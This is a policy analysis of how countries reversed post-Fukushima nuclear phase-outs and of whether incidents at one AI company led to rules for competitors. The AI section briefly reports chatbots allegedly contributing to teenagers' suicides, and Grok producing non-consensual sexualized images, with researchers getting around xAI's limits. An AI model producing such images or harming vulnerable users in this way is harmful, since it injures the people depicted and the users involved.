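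According to Kharecha and Sato, United Nations assessments expected no widespread health effects from radiation but found that the evacuation, the loss of livelihoods and the fear of fallout had seriously harmed mental health. Death tolls also leave out much of the damage, since tens of thousands of people lost their homes for years and some towns have never recovered.

Some engineers think much of this harm was avoidable. *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* uses the J-value, the ratio of a safety measure's cost to the value of the life expectancy it adds. After Chernobyl, the Soviet authorities and their successors permanently relocated about 335,000 people. By this method, only 10 to 20 per cent of them needed to leave, according to a summary from the University of Bristol. Of the 220,000 people moved in a second wave that began in 1990,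 even the 900 most exposed would have lost only about three months of life expectancy by staying.

The University of Bristol's *Evacuating a nuclear disaster area is (usually) a waste of time* considers the objection that people have a right to be moved if radiation threatens their lives at all. It replies that relocation can harm the people it is meant to help, and points to the lasting psychological damage among those who left Chernobyl. This argument is convincing against permanent relocation to avoid a small dose, but it applies less to the first days of an accident, when officials do not know how large the release will be.

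Deaths from the evacuation should count as part of the harm of an accident, because a government deciding whether to keep reactors running has to expect that frightened officials will again evacuate too many people too fast. If governments handled accidents better, the case for closing reactors would be weaker.

### The accident rate at which closure breaks even

In *The Unintended Consequences*, Winters reports the German study's death estimates by fuel, which allow a rough comparison. With the phase-out, pollution from hard coal killed 3,776 people a year and pollution from lignite killed 4,143. Without it, the figures would have been 2,871 and 3,988. By these estimates, replacement coal killed about 1,060 people a year, while Kharecha and Sato's rate gives 480.

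Closing the reactors breaks even if it prevents as many deaths as the coal causes:

deaths per accident ÷ deaths per year from coal = years between accidents at which closure breaks even

If an accident kills 1,360 people, as at Fukushima, and coal kills 1,060 a year, the closed reactors would have to have one such accident about every 1.3 years. The result changes with the size of the accident:

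| Deaths per accident | Break-even if coal kills 1,060 a year | Break-even if coal kills 480 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,360 (Fukushima) | one accident every 1.3 years | every 2.8 years |
| 10,000 | every 9 years | every 21 years |
| 50,000 | every 47 years | every 104 years |

The death toll in the last row is close to the top of the range projected for Chernobyl, about 4,000 to 60,000 eventual deaths. Between eight and ten reactors were closed during the study period, so even at that toll, closing them would be justified only if they had an accident about once every 400 to 900 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years and had three accidents in which large cores melted, or one in about 4,700 reactor-years. Chernobyl, whose reactor had no proper containment, released far more radioactivity than the other two.

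Counting only deaths favours keeping the reactors, because the main damage at Fukushima was to land, homes and the economy. Jarvis and colleagues did the calculation in money. They assumed that without the phase-out Germany would have closed its reactors by 2032 instead of 2022, and that the phase-out costs $12 billion a year for the 21 years from 2011:

$12 billion × 21 ≈ $250 billion

$250 billion ÷ $750 billion ≈ 0.33

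Closing Germany's reactors would break even only if the country otherwise faced a one-in-three chance of an accident as costly as Fukushima in those 21 years. An estimate based on past accidents gives the whole world a 50 per cent chance of one in any period of 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so a proportional share of that risk would give it a 0.4 to 0.9 per cent chance over 21 years.

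The break-even probability falls to about one in ten at the lowest cost in the published version, €3 billion a year, but that is still at least ten times the estimated risk. An accident in Germany might cost more than Fukushima, where much of the radioactivity blew out over the Pacific. But at a risk of 0.9 per cent and the 2020 study's cost, an accident would have to cost about $27 trillion for the shutdowns to break even, roughly seven times Germany's annual output.

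### Japan's halt and the shorter pauses

The same method gives a much closer result for Japan than for the German closures. According to the industry ministry, replacing nuclear power cost an average of 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014. At 35 to 80 trillion yen per accident, the halt would have covered its fuel costs if it prevented one accident like Fukushima every 11 to 26 years. Japan's reactors had run for about 1,500 reactor-years by 2011 and had one such accident. At that rate, the 48 undamaged reactors would have another about every 31 years. The halt also caused deaths through higher bills and dirtier air, so its costs slightly exceeded its benefits.

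One accident is too little evidence for a reliable estimate of the accident rate, and an estimate based on the world's record would make another accident look far less likely. But in 2011 nobody had good grounds to assume that Japan's other coastal plants were much better protected than Fukushima Daiichi. The case for keeping them off weakened as owners acquired mobile generators and raised their defences, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority took years to review plants that already had most of these. On these figures, a halt of a year or two looks defensible, but a halt of ten years or more does not if the reactor's owner had made the main improvements.

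Short pauses of a whole fleet are hard to justify. At the rates above, three months of replacement coal would have killed between 120 and 265 Germans, though the true number was probably smaller because demand is low in spring. The moratorium avoided a meltdown risk of about 1 in 5,700 by the American benchmark. Even if a meltdown would have killed 50,000 people, the moratorium saved only about nine lives in expectation. A pause makes more sense for a single plant with a specific fault, or when a safety check requires the reactor to be off.

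Permanently closing the oldest plants required evidence that they were less safe, and the review by Germany's Reactor Safety Commission had found no clear pattern by age. Age affects whether a new safety system is worth its cost, as at Ikata 1 in Japan, because an old reactor has fewer years left to recover the expense. But once the regulator has set the safety standard, the owner can decide whether to upgrade or close a plant, so the state does not have to choose which plants close.

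### Refusing a catastrophe

Some people reject this way of deciding because they think a society is entitled to refuse a risk of catastrophe even if more people die on average as a result. Several members of Germany's Ethics Commission took a view like this in 2011. The arguments for it are stronger than its critics usually admit.

One argument for the phase-out is that people reasonably pay to avoid disasters. A homeowner buys fire insurance although the premium exceeds the expected loss, because losing the house would ruin the family. Losing a region might do the same to a country. Jarvis and colleagues accept that a cautious enough government could prefer the phase-out for this reason. But the premium would be about 35 times the expected loss in their central case, and people who would pay double the expected loss for fire insurance might not pay that much.

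Another argument is that nobody should trust the probabilities. TEPCO's engineers had thought a wave of that size too unlikely to plan for. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a safety estimate is wrong and the true risk is a hundred times higher. The expected risk is then about six times the estimate (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95), and most of it comes from the possibility of error. This is a strong objection to engineers' calculations for a single plant, but it is weaker against a rate based on actual accidents, since that rate already includes the ones engineers thought almost impossible.

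The strongest argument for the shutdowns seems to be about consent. The people who would lose their homes in an accident did not all agree to live with the risk, and money cannot replace a town where their families have lived for generations. A government can refuse to impose that risk on some citizens to give the rest cheaper or cleaner power. Voters can make that choice too, and in a 2015 survey 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out.

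Coal raises the same problem, however. The people its smoke kills did not consent either, and nobody can tell them apart from those who would have died anyway. Neidell and colleagues make a similar criticism of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a possible danger before they have proof of it. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who objects that governments applying the principle consider the risk of one option and ignore the risk of whatever replaces it. Refusing every technology with a catastrophic worst case would also rule out large dams, since the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao dam killed tens of thousands of people. Burning coal adds to climate change, which also carries catastrophic risks, and Germany's nuclear phase-out increased its emissions from electricity by about 13 per cent.

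Defenders of the shutdowns can point out that Germany is giving up coal as well, but it chose to close its last reactors in 2023 and let some coal plants run until as late as 2038. Refusing to risk a catastrophe is a coherent reason to build no new reactors and to retire the old ones as clean power replaces them, but it gives much less support to closing reactors before coal plants.

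## Has the retreat from nuclear power been reversed?

Most of the governments that turned away from nuclear power after Fukushima have adopted policies more favourable to it since 2022. Belgium repealed its phase-out law, France dropped its target of cutting nuclear power to 50 per cent of its electricity, and Japan plans to replace old reactors with new ones. Germany has kept its phase-out. Reactors have returned to service much more slowly than policies have changed. Outside Japan, no plant that closed permanently under a phase-out policy has run again.

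### From safety to supply

In 2021, Russia supplied more than 40 per cent of the European Union's gas imports. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it cut off most of its pipeline deliveries, and that August the European wholesale gas price passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its normal level. Electricity became expensive too, because gas plants are often the last ones the market calls on and therefore set the price.

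The debate in 2011 was mainly about reactor accidents, but Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine drew attention to the risks of the alternatives. A reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, and its owner can store the next load on site, while a country that loses its gas supply may have only a few months' worth in storage. But Russia also enriches a large share of the uranium that European reactors use, which limits this advantage. A shared defect can also take several reactors out of service at once. In 2022 EDF stopped a dozen French reactors to check their pipes for corrosion cracks, and French nuclear output fell to its lowest level since 1988.

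Climate targets gave governments another reason to keep reactors. At the UN climate conference in December 2023, more than 20 countries, including France, Japan and the United States, pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Electricity demand also began to grow again in rich countries. Japan's industry ministry expects AI data centres to increase demand sharply, according to Japan Herald's *Japan proposes rebuilding ageing nuclear plants to meet power demand*. Then, in 2026, the war between the United States and Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's liquefied gas. The Straits Times' *Japan’s top Chubu execs to resign* cites this war as one reason for nuclear power's return to prominence in Japan. Only about a tenth of Japan's liquefied gas comes from the Middle East, so the country is more at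 risk from higher prices than from shortages.

The gas crisis did not start every reversal. President Emmanuel Macron announced six new French reactors two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, although gas prices had already been rising for months.

### Japan's law, plan and target

A May 2023 law changed how Japan counts a reactor's age. Since 2012 the age limit had been 40 years, with one extension of up to 20. Owners may now exclude time a reactor spent offline because of new safety rules or court orders, so a reactor idle for ten years for these reasons could run until 70 years after it first started.

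Japan's energy plan of February 2025 dropped the promise, made in every plan since 2014, to reduce dependence on nuclear power. It sets a target for nuclear power to supply about 20 per cent of electricity by fiscal 2040, up from 9.4 per cent in fiscal 2024. The target is still well below the 29 per cent supplied in 2010.

On 31 July 2026 Japanese ministers set a target of rebuilding two to five reactors by the 2040s, the first government-wide target of its kind since the accident (Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Rebuild 2-5 Nuclear Reactors by 2040s*). The industry ministry's June draft had also given a figure of 11 to 14 by the 2050s (World Nuclear News' *Japan proposes replacement of up to 14 nuclear reactors* (2026)). The government expects a power shortage once the existing reactors reach 60 years of operation. Owners have closed 21 reactors since the accident, including the six at Fukushima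 Daiichi, so even five new ones by the 2040s would replace fewer than a quarter of them. No company has begun building a replacement.

### Laws changed after the reactors had closed

| Country | Decision since 2022 | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Repealed the phase-out law in May 2025 | Two may run until 2035, five closed between 2022 and 2025 |
| France | Repealed the 50 per cent target in June 2023 | Six new ones planned, the first for 2038 at the earliest |
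| South Korea | Dropped its phase-out policy in 2022 | Two under construction at Shin Hanul, two more large ones planned |
| Switzerland | Cabinet proposed in August 2025 to lift the ban on new plants | Four still running, none planned |
| Italy | Cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to allow nuclear power again | None |
| Taiwan | Allowed longer lifetimes in May 2025 | All six closed |

Belgium's parliament voted to repeal the country's nuclear phase-out law by 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, a margin almost as wide as that of Germany's 2011 vote for closure. Soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government had decided to keep the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, for ten more years. Their owner, Engie, had been preparing to leave the nuclear business, so the government had to take a half share in them and cap Engie's payment for nuclear waste at €15 billion. Tihange 1 and Doel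 2 closed in the autumn of 2025, months after the repeal.

Taiwan's legislature changed its law on 13 May 2025, and the last reactor, Maanshan 2, shut down four days later when its licence expired. In August, a referendum was held on whether to restart Maanshan once the authorities had confirmed that it was safe. About 74 per cent voted yes, but the 4.3 million yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. The economics ministry has since judged a restart feasible.

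South Korea adopted a phase-out in 2017 under President Moon Jae-in, who cited Fukushima when he announced it. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, resumed the two reactor projects that Moon had suspended. The next president, Lee Jae-myung, came from Moon's party and had doubts about new plants, but in January 2026 his government confirmed two more. This is probably the firmest reversal, because it survived a change of government and the country had never stopped building reactors.

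Switzerland and Italy have changed least in practice. Swiss opponents can force a popular vote on any law that lifts the ban, as they could in 2017. Italian voters have rejected nuclear power twice.

### Spain after the election

Spain kept its reactors running after Fukushima and did not agree to close them until 2019, when their owners and Enresa, the state company for nuclear waste, settled on dates between 2027 and 2035. Germany's example may have made that decision easier. In Heatmap's *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026), the journalist Alexander Kaufman recalls asking the representative of a Spanish clean energy association in 2024 what could change the plan. Referring to Germany, she told him, "We are following them." One lobbyist's remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that the German exit influenced countries that had not reacted to the accident itself.

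The Socialist government of Pedro Sánchez had already begun to ease its plan to close Spain's reactors. In August 2026 it allowed the two reactors at Almaraz, due to close in 2027 and 2028, to run until 8 June 2030, but kept 2035 as the end date for the whole fleet, according to Telecinco's *Qué dicen los programas electorales sobre energía, cambio climático y medio ambiente* (2026).

On 29 November the conservative People's Party (PP) and the far-right Vox won a majority between them. The PP has promised to abolish the timetable and begin extending the plants' lives within 100 days of taking office, if the nuclear regulator agrees. Vox also wants to study new reactors next to the existing ones, according to El Món's *El futur d'Ascó i Vandellòs, pendent del gir nuclear*. In early December the parties were still negotiating to form a government, so the old timetable remained in force.

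The PP argues that nuclear power is essential to preventing another blackout like the one that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025. The official report blamed several causes, including too little capacity to control grid voltage and power stations that disconnected when they apparently should not have. Keeping the reactors might help control voltage, but other equipment would too. The head of the main renewable energy association told Friedman, in *El giro a la derecha en España trae incertidumbre*, that ending the phase-out was not good news for his industry, which would have to compete with the reactors.

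The owners also have to want an extension. The owners of Garoña, a boiling water reactor with a Mark I containment, shut it down in December 2012 to avoid a new tax. The regulator said in 2017 that it could run again if they made improvements, but the owners disagreed with each other about whether to go on, and a PP government refused the licence. The PP now proposes to abolish a 7 per cent tax on electricity generation that the owners have long complained about.

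### Germany did not reverse

In 2022 Germany had three reactors left, which supplied about 6 per cent of its electricity. Economy minister Robert Habeck, of the Greens, wanted to keep two of them in reserve, while the Free Democrats wanted all three to run into 2024. On 17 October Chancellor Olaf Scholz overruled both parties and ordered all three to keep running until 15 April 2023, without new fuel. Germany meanwhile brought coal plants back into service.

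Patrick Graichen, Habeck's state secretary at the time, has since conceded that Germany would have had more electricity at relatively low cost if the reactors had kept running. Világgazdaság's *Ennyi volt, végül csak elismerték* (2026), a hostile account based on German conservative media, adds that an official proposed in 2022 to study a limited extension, but the memo went no further than Graichen's office. The ministry had argued that no fuel was available in time. Westinghouse, the supplier, disputed this and said that nobody had asked whether it could deliver faster.

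Friedrich Merz, who became German chancellor in 2025, called the country's exit from nuclear power a "serious strategic mistake" in January 2026. Two months later he said it was irreversible.

In June a group of former plant managers, including former heads of Emsland, Biblis and Philippsburg, wrote to Merz that he was wrong about the second point. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that they considered a restart technically feasible, based on a study by Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a pro-nuclear association. The study claims that owners could modernize up to 14 reactors, some of them extensively dismantled, and that investors would pay for this without subsidies.

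The letter itself lists the obstacles. Parliament would have to amend the Atomic Energy Act, and the plants would need new permits and environmental assessments. Dismantling would have to stop, but since 2017 the law has required owners to dismantle closed plants without delay. The operators have no interest in running reactors again. The managers blame electricity market rules, but the operators have also received compensation and set aside money for demolition. The figure of 14 is hard to believe because only 17 reactors were left in 2011, so it must include several that closed that year.

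A restart in Germany also lacks the votes in parliament. Merz's Christian Democrats and the far-right AfD, which proposed a restart in March 2026, together hold more than half the seats, but Merz refuses to work with the AfD and governs with the Social Democrats, who support the nuclear exit. In Spain, the PP is willing to work with Vox. This difference in party politics may matter as much as any difference in the two countries' need for electricity.

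Germany is still debating nuclear power. Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reports that the expert council of the think tank R21 called in November 2026 for nuclear power to play a larger role in the country. Hospodářské noviny's *Vrací se Němci k jádru?* reports that the government wants to buy a stake in an internationally important nuclear company, but puts the chance of new German reactors close to zero.

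### What a new law cannot restore

A government can lift a pause in a day, but demolition is harder to reverse. China lifted its pause within two years of the accident. In October 2025, crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, a German plant whose last reactor had stopped less than four years earlier. Once workers have cut up the pipes and pumps around a reactor, its owner has to buy and license replacements to restart it, and at some point a new plant is cheaper.

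Whether a closed reactor can restart depends heavily on what its owner does after closure. Unit 1, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and its owner left it largely intact. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy its output for 20 years to match the power its data centres use, and the owner began preparing the reactor for a restart.

Operators also lose trained staff, even where the plant survives, as TEPCO found at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. According to the managers' letter, Germany still has engineers who know its reactor type, partly because similar plants run in Spain, Switzerland and Brazil. But more of these engineers retire each year.

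Some of the lasting changes were intentional. Japan has kept its 2013 safety standards and the EU its 2014 directive, so the plants that restart are better protected than they were in 2011.

### Polls from 2022 to 2026

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 2022 (Asahi) | Restart the reactors that are offline? | 38% for, 47% against |
| Japan, March 2022 (Nikkei) | Restart reactors if safety is ensured? | 53% for, 38% against |
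| Germany, August 2022 (ARD) | What should happen to the last three reactors? | 15% close on time, 41% run a few months longer, 41% use long term |
| Japan, February 2023 (Asahi) | Same as 2022 | 51% for, 42% against |
| Germany, April 2023 (ARD) | Is the exit right or wrong? | 34% right, 59% wrong |
| United States, March 2025 (Gallup) | Favour nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity? | 61% in favour |

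The first two Japanese polls were only a month apart, but Russia invaded Ukraine between them, and the second poll's question assumed that the reactors would be safe. The two Asahi polls are the most comparable because they used the same question, and they show a rise of 13 points in a year. American support was slightly higher in 2025 than just before Fukushima. In two South Korean polls in January 2026, between 60 and 70 per cent of respondents said the planned new reactors should go ahead.

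Public support for nuclear power has mostly recovered, though this took more than a decade. Public opinion had sped up Germany's closures in 2011, and most Germans still supported the phase-out in 2015. By the time most thought it a mistake, three reactors were left and the government had not ordered new fuel, so the change in opinion could not reverse the closures in 2023.

### Hamaoka and the spread of distrust

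On 5 January 2026 Chubu Electric, which was applying to restart Units 3 and 4 at its Hamaoka plant, admitted that it might have understated the earthquake risk there. The plant had shut down in 2011 at the prime minister's request. If distrust of one company still spread easily to others, it should have spread after this scandal.

A plant must withstand the strongest shaking that engineers expect at the site. They cannot know exactly how a fault will rupture, so they calculate the shaking under different assumptions. Chubu told the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that it calculated 20 earthquake waves and used the one closest to the average. But according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), staff first picked the wave they wanted and then chose 19 others that made it look average. For example, if an unbiased set of waves averages 1,000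 units of shaking but the company wants to design for 800, it can pick a wave of 800 and discard stronger waves until the other 19 also average about 800.

A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices in at least 208. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the falsification began by 2012 and that managers dismissed warnings from staff in 2019 and 2021. After the NRA began its interviews in May 2025, staff overwrote data to hide the evidence. The president and chairman resigned, and on 25 September Chubu withdrew both applications, the first withdrawal for misconduct in the NRA's history (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*). Chubu submitted an improvement plan in November and hopes to apply again, but the review would start over, and the first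 one had already taken more than a decade.

Some distrust did reach beyond the company. The governor of Shizuoka, where Hamaoka stands, said the affair undermined residents' trust in Chubu and in "the nuclear power business", according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data* reported that Chubu's president said the affair could shake the foundations of that business, and that Chubu's shares fell 8.2 per cent.

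But restarts elsewhere went on. TEPCO started Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 sixteen days after the disclosure, although it had the most to fear from renewed distrust. Ministers adopted the rebuilding target in July, and in September the chief cabinet secretary said nuclear policy had not changed. No other governor or mayor appears to have withdrawn consent because of Hamaoka. The number of reactors in operation fell from 13 in January to 11 in August, but routine inspections can easily cause a change of that size.

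This is a mild test, because nobody was hurt and the reactors involved had been off for almost 15 years. The regulator could also treat the fraud as one company's misconduct and punish only that company, which it could not do with a tsunami. No poll in the table is recent enough to show whether the scandal changed Japanese opinion. In January, Associated Press' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026) described opinion as still divided.

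The NRA nevertheless had good reason to look at the other utilities. It had broadly accepted Hamaoka's earthquake figures in September 2023 and learned of the fraud only from a whistleblower in February 2025. It also relies on utilities' own calculations at other sites, so another company could have deceived it in the same way. Rechecking those calculations would apply a generic lesson rather than spread distrust, and it would not require stopping any reactors. It is unclear how much of this rechecking the NRA has done.

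## Have incidents at one AI company led to rules for the others?

After five well-known incidents between 2018 and early 2026, authorities usually halted only the company involved. New laws for its competitors followed in two cases, and each took close to a year or longer to apply. Two of the incidents involved self-driving cars, two chatbots and one an image generator.

### Uber, 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators later found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever it was in self-driving mode.

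Uber stopped its tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto the day after the death (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident*). A week later, Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona, although he had courted self-driving car companies with light regulation. In May, Uber ended its programme in the Phoenix area and dismissed 300 test drivers (Pullen, 2018, *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*).

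Three other companies paused their tests. Toyota cited the emotional toll on its drivers, while Ford, Nissan, General Motors and Google's sister company Waymo continued testing, according to Automotive Fleet. Nvidia, which supplied chips for Uber's cars, wanted to learn more about the crash first, according to The Drive's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash* (2018). That was a reasonable check for a shared defect, though Nvidia's chief executive soon said that Uber had developed its own sensing and driving technology. Only nuTonomy paused because a government asked it to, and the request, from the city of Boston, is a small example of contagion.

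No general halt followed. California began accepting applications for driverless tests two weeks after the death, as planned, and Waymo opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix that December. In 2021 the federal road safety agency ordered all companies to report crashes of automated cars, but by then it had looked into many crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system.

### Cruise and Waymo, 2023

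On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

On 24 October California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*. The department considered the cars unsafe, and KQED reported that it also accused Cruise of failing to disclose full details of the collision. The department said Cruise had first shown officials video only up to the moment the taxi stopped, but Cruise disputed this.

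Waymo kept carrying passengers on the same streets. In August another state agency had allowed both companies, on the same day, to charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour. In March 2024 that agency let Waymo expand to Los Angeles. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis at the end of 2024, so Waymo lost its main rival in San Francisco.

The collision did raise the question of whether driverless cars in general can detect a person underneath them. California could ask Waymo about this without stopping its service. But withholding information was Cruise's own conduct, so it gave the department no reason to act against Waymo.

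### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, note that the order followed months of heavy media coverage. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages and had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models.

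OpenAI blocked access from Italy. On 12 April the Garante (2023) listed its conditions for lifting the order, including an information campaign on radio, television and the internet about the use of personal data for training. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

The day after the Garante set its conditions, the EU's data protection authorities formed a task force to cooperate and exchange information about possible enforcement against ChatGPT, according to Mondaq. Italy's concern thus spread to regulators in other countries, but not to other AI companies.

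The Garante did act against other chatbots, one at a time. It restricted Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023, before it acted on ChatGPT. In January 2025 it blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. Google delayed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023, after the Irish regulator asked for more information about privacy. The Italian order against ChatGPT may have made the Irish regulator more careful, but Google had already left the EU out of Bard's first release, nine days before the order.

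### Companion chatbots

A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities. A 16-year-old in California died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Both families sued, claiming that the chatbots had contributed to the deaths. Character.AI settled the Florida case in early 2026, so no court decided whether its chatbot had contributed.

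On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The FTC (2025) issued the orders under its power to conduct wide-ranging studies "that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose", and they did not accuse any company of wrongdoing or require any product to be withdrawn.

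The two deaths were one reason to look at the whole industry. Another was that in August 2025 Reuters had published internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children to take a break at least every three hours. The boy's mother in Florida campaigned for the bill, which a state senator had introduced before the second death. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, fearing it would stop children from using such chatbots at all.

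The law treats the deaths as a sign of a general risk, since any chatbot that acts as a friend could respond badly to a suicidal teenager. The law is weaker evidence of contagion, because companies whose products already met its requirements had little to change.

### Grok and the European ban

In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added image editing to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Within days users were making sexualized pictures of real women and girls without their consent. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks. xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then disabled it for everyone in places where such pictures are illegal, but researchers found ways around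 the limits, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026).

These measures applied only to X and Grok, but the EU's ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, applies to every company. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, forbids selling systems intended to make intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It also forbids selling systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce such images and that lack adequate safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse. Users may not make such images with any system. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

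### How far did Grok cause the ban?

The order of events suggests that the Grok scandal prompted the ban. The Commission's original proposal for the omnibus, in November 2025, did not include one. The Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament both added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament's lead negotiators had left it out of their first draft even after the scandal, Digital Watch reported. The Next Web reports that France and Spain pushed for the ban, and that Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package without it.

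The Commission was less certain that Europe needed a new rule. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Parliament that it was considering an explicit ban, according to European Newsroom. But she thought existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, already did much to address the problem, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. On 11 March the Commission confirmed in a letter that those laws did not ban AI systems capable of making sexual deepfakes. Seck and Maier (2026) explain in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that the Digital Services Act covers images that people share on a network like X, but not an app that undresses people in photographs and sends the result only to its user.

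The problem was older than Grok. In 2024 the EU gave its members until June 2027 to make creating and sharing such images a crime. In May 2025 EUobserver's *What is Europe doing about deepfake porn?* called for holding AI providers accountable, citing Spanish schoolgirls whose classmates had used free software to make nude pictures of them. Britain announced a ban on undressing apps in December 2025, days before the Grok feature appeared. The AI Act also requires the Commission to regularly review the Act's list of forbidden practices. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, criticized lawmakers for rushing the EU ban and using the wrong procedure when this review already existed.

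The Grok scandal probably determined the timing of the EU's ban and the choice of law. Without it, the EU might well have adopted a similar ban a year or more later. The amending law's reasons for the ban refer to the widespread use of such systems and to undressing apps, but do not name Grok.

The ban also would not necessarily cover many of Grok's pictures, as Seck and Maier point out. It applies to realistic images of intimate body parts or explicit sexual activity, and many of the pictures showed women in bikinis. One of the women was Sweden's deputy prime minister.

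The ban changes little for most of Grok's competitors. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the package, told Soares (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, 2026) that most providers already had safeguards and that their costs would be minimal. The scandal added one prohibition to the AI Act, but the same package postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

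The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta on the day the ban took effect what they were doing about undressing apps on their services. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed an authority to enforce the AI Act.

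### The five cases compared

| Incident | Response to the firm | Response to competitors | Time | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber car kills a pedestrian, 2018 | Arizona suspended its tests | Three paused, one of them at a city's request; most carried on | 8 days to Arizona's suspension | Halt for Uber, mostly voluntary pauses elsewhere |
| Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian, 2023 | California suspended two permits | Waymo kept running and later expanded | 22 days | Halt for Cruise only |
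| ChatGPT leaks user data, 2023 | Italy's order kept it offline for four weeks | No joint measure; separate cases against Replika and DeepSeek | 10 days from the leak to the order | Halt and inquiry for OpenAI only |
| Two teenagers die after using chatbots, 2024–25 | Lawsuits and an FTC order | FTC orders to other companies; a California law for all | 18 months from the first death to the orders, almost 20 to the law | Inquiry, then rule |
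| Grok makes sexualized images, 2025–26 | Investigations in the EU and Britain; blocks in two countries | EU ban for all | Under 3 months to a political deal, 11 to the ban | Inquiry and short halts for Grok, rule for all |

Apart from Boston's request to nuTonomy, no government in these cases made a competitor stop.

### One firm or the whole industry

Whether an incident at one company leads to rules for others depends largely on which type of authority responds. A motor vehicle department or a data protection authority decides about one company at a time, while a parliament normally writes a law for a kind of product. In Grok's case, the European Commission and Ofcom investigated X, while lawmakers wrote a rule for everyone.

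Individual permits made it easy for California to suspend Cruise without suspending Waymo. But individual permits don't guarantee that governments will treat firms separately. Every German and Japanese reactor had its own licence too, and governments still kept undamaged reactors shut down. California could also act on a visible difference between the two companies' conduct. San Francisco's officials had opposed the expansion of both companies, but state agencies issued the permits, so the city could not block Waymo as Japanese governors and mayors could block a reactor restart.

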